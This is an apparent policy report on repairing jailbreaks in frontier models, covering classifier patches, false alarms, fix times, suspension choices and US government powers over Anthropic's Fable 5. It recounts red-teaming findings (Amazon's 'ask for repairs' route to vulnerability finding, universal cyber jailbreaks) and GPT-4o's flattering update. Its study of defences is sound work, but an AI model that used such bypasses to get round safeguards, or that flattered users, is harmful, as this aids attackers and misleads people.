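Later research suggests that the effects of a single round of retraining do not last. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector trained on one month of labelled data and found that its performance declined over the next nine months. The paper attributes this to attackers changing their methods as developers train models to resist known jailbreaks. Retraining the detector regularly, for example every week, countered the decline. The detector could also learn from its own labels. This risks reinforcing its mistakes, but the attacks in this data changed slowly enough for the method to work.

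Developers have also added tools that increase the work of fixing a jailbreak. In 2026 OpenAI introduced classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful content while it writes an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that these signs differ between models, so the company has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one. OpenAI would therefore have to repeat a fix to one model's classifiers on the next model.

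Anthropic did not expect to keep every serious jailbreak closed, even with fast repairs. In 2025 it estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days (36 to 73 days a year). It considered this tolerable because it expected weapons builders to need help for much longer than a day, and because most jailbreaks made the answers worse.

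### The Fable 5 repair

Anthropic trained its new Fable 5 classifier while working with the government, and reported that it blocked the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company said that in a very small fraction of cases the model might still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or say how the classifier performed on reworded versions of the technique. The figure is therefore good evidence that the company fixed the flaw Amazon reported, but much weaker evidence that the classifier blocks anything else.

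Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign uses, which the classifiers are not intended to block. But some false positives were hard to avoid, because the Amazon researchers had got their results by asking the model to fix code, and a classifier that flags such requests will also tend to flag a programmer's request to fix a bug. The programmer still gets an answer, because Fable 5 notifies users of a block and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

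False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests, of which 100 are attacks, and the classifier catches 99% of the attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It blocks 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests. If the developer makes the classifier strict enough to catch the last attack, and it now wrongly blocks 2%, it blocks about 10,000 more legitimate requests to stop one more attack. That may be worth doing if the attack could shut down a power grid, but probably not if other models would provide the same help.

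Loosening a classifier safely seems to take longer than tightening one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and corrected this only in August. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

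A patch that a government demands immediately is therefore likely to block some harmless requests too. OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. The model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI said it would start conservatively and reduce the inconvenience to ordinary users over time.

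### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly may get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of getting through, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, that probability is about 10% for ten attempts, 50% for 69, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Anthropic reported a block rate above 99% for the Amazon technique, so the true figures would be lower. At a miss rate of 0.1%, for example, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be about 10%.

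Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier's misses may all come from a few kinds of request. An attacker who needs one of those would then succeed at once, while another could submit the same blocked request a thousand times and fail every time. Attackers' chances may also improve with practice, because if the system tells them it has blocked a request, they can change the wording and try again.

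On the other hand, every failed attempt may leave a trace. Towards the end of UK AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, although a patient one could open new accounts.

Getting past the classifier also doesn't guarantee harm. A bypass may only unlock requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks as a safety margin, as Anthropic says the Amazon prompt did. An attacker may also need many answers. If a project takes 30 answers and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting one, the attacker will need about 3,000 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the same technique works on every question, which is why OpenAI concentrates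 on universal jailbreaks in its cyber testing.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early classifier, 339 people got past the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four got past all eight. Averaged over the questions, successful jailbreak answers scored about 70% as high for useful detail as answers from an unprotected model. That gap probably overstates the loss of capability because, as Anthropic pointed out, people moved on once they had a passing answer instead of trying to improve it.

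More recent evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak hardly weakened it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, its success rate fell to zero.

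### Documented jailbreaks and fix times

Developers rarely publish how long a fix took. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve OpenAI, which has described its work with government testers in some detail.

| Model | Who found the flaw | What they found | Time to fix | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Two software flaws, combined with an attack that hijacked the AI agent | One business day | No retest described |
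| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards | No individual times; teams met about weekly | UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK AISI | A universal cyber jailbreak, developed in six hours | Not known | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon | A way to get vulnerabilities identified by asking for repairs | At most three weeks | CAISI tested the new safeguards |
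| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Four private testing organisations | Jailbreaks, number not given | At most 36 days, before launch | Testing continued after launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026 | UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Work on the reported ones by launch | UK AISI expected to find similar ones |

The one-day repair is the least representative of these cases because programmers could correct the two software flaws directly. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but its team then combined them with the hijacking technique in an attack that worked about half the time. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says Anthropic also made concrete security improvements after CAISI's tests that year.

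Some findings concern the design of the safeguards and have no quick fix. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. FAR.AI still criticized OpenAI for relying heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, because the other protections might not be enough if an attacker defeated that monitoring. A developer can't remove this kind of weakness by training on more examples.

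An outsider may learn little from a company's statement that it has fixed every reported jailbreak, as the two GPT-5.6 cases show. OpenAI mitigated all the findings of the four private organisations before launch. But UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and they worked even on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, which is weaker than saying it had fixed them.

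UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system, see the exact wording of its policies and watch its classifiers' verdicts in real time. A criminal would lack this access, so work that took the testers a few hours might take an outsider weeks. But the private organisations could also see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, so access alone probably doesn't explain why the two groups' results left such different impressions.

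UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but could not confirm whether OpenAI had fixed it. The jailbreak had worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave UK AISI prevented the institute from verifying the final setup, The Decoder reported.

Testers may also run out of time. An evaluator quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said independent testers used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have as few as five days. If a classifier fix takes up to ten days, as Anthropic estimated, a tester with five days may not see the repaired version before the public does.

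### Promised response times

Anthropic has promised a fast response only for the most severe class of jailbreaks. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so much of the harm may have happened before the promise applies. In its June 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it would "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Anthropic decides when the severity is confirmed, so a long investigation would delay the mitigations without breaking the promise. These mitigations could be any of the stopgaps described above, and Anthropic sets no date for the full repair.

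For the classes below that, Anthropic intends to adjust its response to the severity grade but has published no response times. Its figure of 1 to 10 days is an estimate of what it can often do. In 2025, it made one promise with a deadline, about its safeguards against weapons misuse. If it learned of a change that could seriously undermine its case for those safeguards, such as a widely available universal jailbreak, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". That promise never covered cyber misuse, and Anthropic made it under version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

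OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, mitigates them and retests. It also has a rapid-response team. It gives no number of days for any of these steps.

Developers have some reason to avoid a single deadline for all repairs. Fixing a flaw that needs a new kind of defence can take months, and a company rushing to meet a ten-day limit might block a whole subject to be safe. Separate deadlines for acknowledging a report, applying a stopgap and retesting would be much easier to meet, since none depends on solving a research problem. A shared severity scale could help developers agree on these deadlines. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed such a scale in November 2026.

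Barton-Cooper and Gleave think their proposed clearing house, which would publish fix times, could provide a basis for mandatory deadlines. Even without a deadline, published times would help a government judge whether three weeks was slow for a repair like Fable 5's, which it can't do now because there are too few cases.

### What should count as fixed

A developer that calls a jailbreak fixed may mean that the reported prompt no longer works, that close variants also fail, or that the whole class of attack has become impractical. The homework tutor's maker could meet the first standard by blocking one sentence about quadratics. To meet the second, it would have to stop the proofreading trick in every subject. It could hardly prove that it had met the third, because a pupil may always think of another excuse for needing the last line.

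Testing the first claim takes many trials. If the true miss rate were 1%, all 300 of 300 independent attempts would fail about 5% of the time, so 300 straight failures are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Ten would be very weak evidence. For the second claim, someone who has not seen the training examples should write the variants, because a classifier tends to do well on attacks similar to those it was trained on. Anthropic's 2025 test partly met this condition by holding back the later attacks.

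Both tests should use the version that customers receive, and the developer should record the date and model with each result. The developer should also report how useful any remaining answers are to an attacker and how many ordinary requests the new classifier blocks. The second figure is needed because a company could reach a perfect block rate by refusing every question about code.

Someone outside the company should run at least part of the test. Whoever reported the jailbreak is a good choice because they understand the technique and have no reason to accept a superficial fix, though if they are a competitor, they may be slow to admit that the problem is solved. Anthropic promised in June that when it builds safeguards after significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government for independent testing. If the government publishes nothing about the results, everyone else has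 to rely on the developer's summary, as they did with CAISI's view of Fable 5.

The most informative measure for the third claim is probably how much work a skilled tester needs to break the system again. UK AISI's results with OpenAI were encouraging in August 2025, when new universal attacks on the biological safeguards required sophisticated methods and set off many alarms. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 did much worse a year later, when the institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks within hours of starting. A government can therefore be right that a model is still easy to jailbreak even when the developer has worked on every jailbreak it knows about.

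## Deciding whether the model stays available

While staff build and test a patch, the developer has to decide whether people can keep using the model. It can leave the model running unchanged, switch it off for everyone, or restrict part of the service. Developers often combine these measures.

| Measure | How fast it works | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model up and watch for attacks | At once | Attackers can use the jailbreak until staff catch them | Possible victims |
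| Widen the classifier's margin | Probably hours for a stricter setting, often days for a retrained classifier | The classifier blocks more harmless requests | Users whose ordinary work resembles an attack |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | Quickly, if the weaker model is already running | Worse answers | The same users, less severely |
| Switch off a feature or subject | Quickly | All legitimate use of it stops | Everyone who relied on it |
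| Limit access to vetted users | Days to months, because staff must check applicants | Most users lose the model | Individuals and small organisations |
| Suspend the model | Hours | All use stops | Every user |

### What the restrictions cost in practice

A developer can leave a model up and still respond to the jailbreak. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that staff can study attacks and stop them. It admits that this policy hurts it with customers.

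Fable 5 launched with a wider safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Security experts called its refusals "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The June patch made the classifier stricter still. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, so the extra false alarms most affect the people who repair software.

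Falling back to a weaker model makes this less of a problem because the user still gets an answer. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic said around launch that under 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's fallback. The rate may be much higher among security engineers.

The developer also has to decide whether to tell users about the switch. Users who don't know about it may mistake the weaker model's answer for the best the stronger one can do, but a visible switch helps attackers learn which wordings the classifier catches. Fable 5 at first used a hidden fallback for some requests about building frontier language models. Researchers objected, and Anthropic made the fallback visible two days after launch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

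Blocking a whole subject can let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology block because building a more precise classifier first would have taken weeks or months longer. For about two months, the block often redirected people to a weaker model when they asked Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology safeguards on some of its other models.

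Vetting lets a developer keep dangerous abilities available to people it trusts. But Moussouris argues that most organisations that need AI's help with security will never qualify for Mythos. Vetting also depends on the developer choosing well, and officials had already complained about one organisation with access to Mythos.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order also cut off foreign governments, including close allies, many of which were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Thezvi notes that UK AISI lost access too. The order shut out one of the organisations best placed to check a repair.

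### Earlier restrictions on released systems

Before June 2026, companies had restricted released AI systems after complaints, though for different kinds of harm. In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to edit posted pictures with Grok, the model made by xAI (now SpaceXAI). People used it to undress photographs of women and, in some cases, children. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, but anyone who paid could still misuse them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 14 January, about three weeks after the abuse began, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing on the site for any user, paying or not.

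On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited a leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information and an age check. Lutnick's order was harder to apply selectively, because a company can use an internet connection to estimate which country a user is in, but not to determine their nationality.

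OpenAI had an easier choice with GPT-4o because it could return to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Few people lost anything they valued, because the older version could do almost everything the new one could. Moving all Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8 would also have stopped the jailbreak, but customers would have lost the abilities they wanted from Fable 5.

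### Models with openly released weights

None of these restrictions works reliably once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Classifiers, fallbacks and account bans run on the developer's servers. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to undo its refusals. The developer can take the file down and publish a safer version, but it cannot delete existing copies or make anyone update them. If the homework tutor's maker had let schools download the tutor, pupils with an old copy could keep using the proofreading trick indefinitely. The developer therefore has to decide on availability before it publishes the weights.

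This also limits what withdrawing a closed model can achieve. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months, and export controls on American companies do not apply to them. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports the complaint that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. If Moussouris is right, withdrawing Fable 5 could have delayed attackers by a few months at most. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair the most exposed systems, but the June order also took Mythos away from them.

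### No known jailbreak

One strict standard for keeping a model available is that nobody knows a way past its safeguards. In June 2026, WIRED reported that White House officials wanted a stricter standard for Fable 5, with guardrails that nobody could circumvent. Park (2026) summarises WIRED's story in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, but wrongly treats Fable 5 as a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

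Security experts replied that, with current technology, no developer can certify that a model is impossible to jailbreak. Park writes that this would mean proving a negative. A company could prove that it had blocked every attack on a list, but not that nobody would ever think of another. Park warns that such a demand could push developers to make their models look safe on paper without making them safe.

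The administration's reasoning relied partly on how Anthropic had described the model. The company had kept Mythos from the public because it could attack software, then released the same underlying model with guardrails. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks described those guardrails as what separated the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. If a developer promotes a model as dangerous and uses its guardrails as a selling point, officials can reasonably expect the guardrails to work. The administration also reportedly concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop.

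Officials could also use Amodei's own words against him. He said in 2023, according to The Decoder, that "a jailbreak could be life or death" if someone bypassed the safety measures in science and biology. Politico reported, according to IAPP, that officials were "unmoved" by his arguments in June because they thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security concern. One official called the export controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

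The case for strictness does not depend on trusting the administration. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could pose foreseeable risks large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. This is a good argument for guardrails that reliably block access to the model's dangerous abilities, but it does not justify withdrawing a model over a bypass that never reaches them. The two sides disagreed about whether the Amazon prompt reached them.

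The "no known jailbreak" standard is practical in that a developer can't avoid it by disputing a flaw's severity, but no leading model is likely to pass. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested, which supports Anthropic's objection that applying the standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The institute also found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a biological misuse jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. Both models would fail this standard, so the developer of the safer one would get no credit for the improvement.

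The standard also penalizes developers for looking for flaws. A company that invites expert testers will learn of more jailbreaks than one that ignores reports, so the careless company's model is more likely to stay on sale.

In his post of 13 June, Sacks made a smaller demand than the one WIRED later described. He wrote that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Anthropic could meet that demand. Lutnick eventually withdrew the controls, although the new classifier did not catch every attempt and Anthropic still said that full robustness was probably impossible. Officials had therefore either dropped the demand for unbreakable guardrails or never meant it literally.

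### No serious jailbreak

Anthropic prefers to judge a jailbreak by its severity. It designed Fable 5's safeguards so that any jailbreak would either be narrow or require a lot of resources to produce, and relied on monitoring to catch the rest. The Decoder similarly argues that a breach should be judged by its severity and by how fast the developer responds. Software companies also rarely take a product off the market because of a minor flaw. Judging by severity lets a developer concentrate on the jailbreaks that could do serious damage.

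According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, so the model would have passed if only universal jailbreaks count as serious. GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed at launch because of UK AISI's findings. OpenAI could reply that a criminal without the testers' access would need much longer. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the standard from no serious jailbreaks to no serious jailbreaks that can be found quickly.

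Making a flaw slow and expensive to exploit stops only some attackers. A criminal gang may give up after two weeks of failed prompts, while the foreign military intelligence services that worried Lutnick could pay a team of experts for months. A standard based on severity therefore has to specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, as well as who grades a flaw's severity.

### No added risk over models on the market

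In its 12 June statement, Anthropic also argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already deployed. The open letter's signatories made a similar argument, calling Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities, was not covered by the restrictions. On this view, withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another.

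The signatories' claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Both claims can be true of the Amazon technique, because a bypass may give access only to a model's ordinary abilities.

Thezvi proposes an experiment to test whether the technique helps Fable 5 find flaws in harder code that weaker models would miss, which Anthropic's comparison did not test. Testers would take valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would then attack the software, some using Fable 5 with the Amazon technique and others using the two weaker models. If the Fable group did clearly better, that would show the jailbreak added risk. If it did no better over many trials, Anthropic's argument would be much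 stronger. The government and Anthropic could have run a small version during the two weeks of talks, since Anthropic had all three Claude models and knew what Mythos had found.

Even a careful comparison leaves out scale. A model used by hundreds of millions of people can give an ability to far more attackers than an equally capable model that few people know how to run. The standard is also circular if every developer points to the others, as the makers of the two homework tutors could.

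### Benefits that exceed the remaining risk

Moussouris defends Fable 5 mainly because it helps defenders. In Luta Security's June post, she called help with finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable thing a model can do for defensive security. A developer or official who applies this standard asks whether the model does more good than harm while the jailbreak remains unfixed. This is the only one of the four standards under which they weigh what people lose when the model is no longer available.

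Those losses are hard to estimate because the same tools help attackers and defenders, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. The open letter's two main claims also conflict. If other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to them and lose little from the ban. But if defenders have lost something irreplaceable, attackers with a working jailbreak may have gained something they couldn't get elsewhere. The signatories can resolve this conflict by considering the two models separately. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked much serious security work, so defenders probably lost more from the suspension of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

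Timing also favours some caution. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it before anyone is safer, while an attacker can use the flaw the same day. A short suspension delays fixes, but it could prevent an attack that may be impossible to undo. However, the delay leaves flaws open that attackers can find with other tools.

Comparing benefits and risks can help a developer choose between a fallback and a full suspension, whereas the other standards mostly give a pass or a fail. But nobody has good figures for the benefits or the risks, and the estimates usually come from the developer, which profits from keeping the model on sale.

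### A five-day repair with numbers

Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak in a coding model and needs five days to patch it. All the figures here are invented:

- Ten attackers a day use the jailbreak.
- Each use has a 1% chance of producing a successful attack that other tools would not have made possible.
- A successful attack does $20 million of damage.
- Two million people use the model each day, and each loses $2 a day if they have to switch to the next best one.
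- Defenders use the model to fix 400 serious flaws a day that other models would miss. If a fix is late, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone exploits the flaw in the meantime, also doing $20 million of damage.

If the model stays up, the developer should expect 0.5 extra attacks on average over the five days (5 × 10 × 0.01), or $10 million of damage. Suspending it prevents that damage but costs users $20 million. It also delays 2,000 fixes, which leads to 0.2 extra attacks on average and another $4 million of damage. Suspension therefore costs $24 million in total, so leaving the model up is better.

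A fallback may be better than either. Suppose the developer sends every security-related request to a weaker model for five days. This stops 90% of the extra attacks, and the rest cost $1 million. It costs users $2 million, a tenth of what suspension would, and defenders $4 million, the same as suspension. The total is $7 million.

The answer changes with the chance that a use of the jailbreak produces an attack that would not otherwise have happened:

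| Added chance of a successful attack per use | Leave the model up | Use the fallback | Suspend the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $6 million | $24 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $7 million | $24 million |
| 3% | $30 million | $9 million | $24 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $26 million | $24 million |

This chance depends largely on capability gain. For the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic in effect put it near zero, which would call for no drastic action, while officials argued as if it were high enough to justify a shutdown. If the chance is 1%, doubling or halving any one of the other figures in the list never makes suspension the option with the lowest expected loss.

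Enormous potential damage can justify suspending the model. If an attack would do $2 billion of damage, suspension costs $420 million, the fallback $502 million and leaving the model up $1 billion. An official who fears an attack on a power grid could therefore favour suspension even if the jailbreak adds only a 1% chance of success. If the jailbreak adds none, the size of the possible attack is no reason to suspend the model.

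The calculation also assumes that the suspension ends when the patch is ready. Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, partly because the government had to agree to its return. In the example, an 18-day suspension would cost ordinary users $72 million instead of $20 million, not counting the longer delay for defenders.

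## What the US and UK governments can request or order

A developer can turn down a government request without legal penalty, but it risks fines or prosecution if it disobeys an order. The US government has mostly relied on requests, made through testing agreements and a voluntary review of new models. Officials had only made requests of Anthropic until 12 June, when the company received a letter from Lutnick that took away most of its choice over whether Fable 5 stayed available. That letter is the only publicly known US order to a developer over a jailbreak, and it rested on export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

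### Testing agreements

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their public release. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do and therefore what a jailbreak might unlock. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models.

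The announcement mentions no duty to fix what CAISI finds, delay a release or withdraw a model. The closest it comes is listing "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. A developer that disputes a finding can keep the model as it is. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in one day, which shows that voluntary testing can lead to fast fixes, but the company had good reasons of its own to make the repair.

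A developer might still take a voluntary finding from CAISI more seriously than the same finding from a university, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Lutnick, who made CAISI the industry's main contact in government, also signed the letter to Anthropic.

UK AISI also tests by agreement, and its findings do not bind developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the institute still expected to find new universal jailbreaks. The institute can pressure a developer by publishing its results. Other British bodies can investigate some harms from AI products, as Ofcom did with Grok, but that case did not involve cyber safeguards.

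### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump set up a wider system of voluntary review a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. His executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a framework with AI developers. Under section 3, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
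- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen well before general availability. The law firm Steptoe notes that an earlier draft reportedly required a 90-day review. The White House pulled that draft shortly before a planned signing in May, after industry leaders objected.

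Whether a model is covered depends on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order has officials build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have crossed it. A model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered. Developers cannot see the benchmark, so they cannot determine on their own whether a model is covered, though officials may share their assessments "as appropriate".

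The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already work in secure facilities and take no money from the developers, but their assessment would take time, which could be a problem within a 30-day review. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

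Section 3 covers models that developers have not yet released. It sets out no procedure for handling jailbreaks found after release, and it does not require developers to fix those found during the review. A developer could let the government test a model for the full 30 days, learn of a serious flaw and release the model anyway without breaching the order.

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway, because it invokes no statute that would support one. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued on the ground that Lutnick's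 letter broke the president's promise.

Section 2(d) set up the federal clearinghouse that Anthropic later agreed to join. It coordinates the search for vulnerabilities in ordinary software such as web servers, checks the ones people find, and helps to prioritise and distribute patches. If someone used a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help the bank repair it, but the order gives it no role in repairing the model's safeguards.

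### What officials had done by December

| Part of the order | Deadline | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July | Launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle |
| Classified cyber benchmark and threshold | 1 August | No published definition of a covered model |
| Voluntary review framework | 1 August | Finished on time, but not published |

Gold Eagle brings together the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA with software organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts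 quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Officials have kept the review framework secret. A White House official told CBS News that it was final and that industry partners would meet to discuss it on 4 August, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

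More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the AI review framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small company could therefore face a review under rules that only its larger rivals had read.

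The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents in early November. No public version appears to have come out by early December. The risk that a developer could train a model to score below the threshold may justify classifying the cyber benchmark, but it doesn't explain why the procedure for using the benchmark must also be secret.

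In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and with it the chance to report jailbreaks before release.

Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes its job as coordinating the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. It might give developers a single point of contact when they answer a safety request. Anthropic lacked one in June, when it dealt with officials from several parts of government.

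### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and officials asked it to start with a smaller group. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was starting "with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The company told officials who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

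OpenAI held back a finished product for 12 days because officials asked it to. There is no known legal order to the company, and officials had not finished the voluntary framework, which was due in August. The closest provision in the executive order lets developers and the government jointly choose partners for early access, but it includes no step for the government to approve a wider release.

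OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. This is good evidence that the request changed OpenAI's plans, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI complied. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. Even without a threat, OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay to keep good relations with a government that was also a customer. But after 12 June, no large developer could assume it could refuse without consequences.

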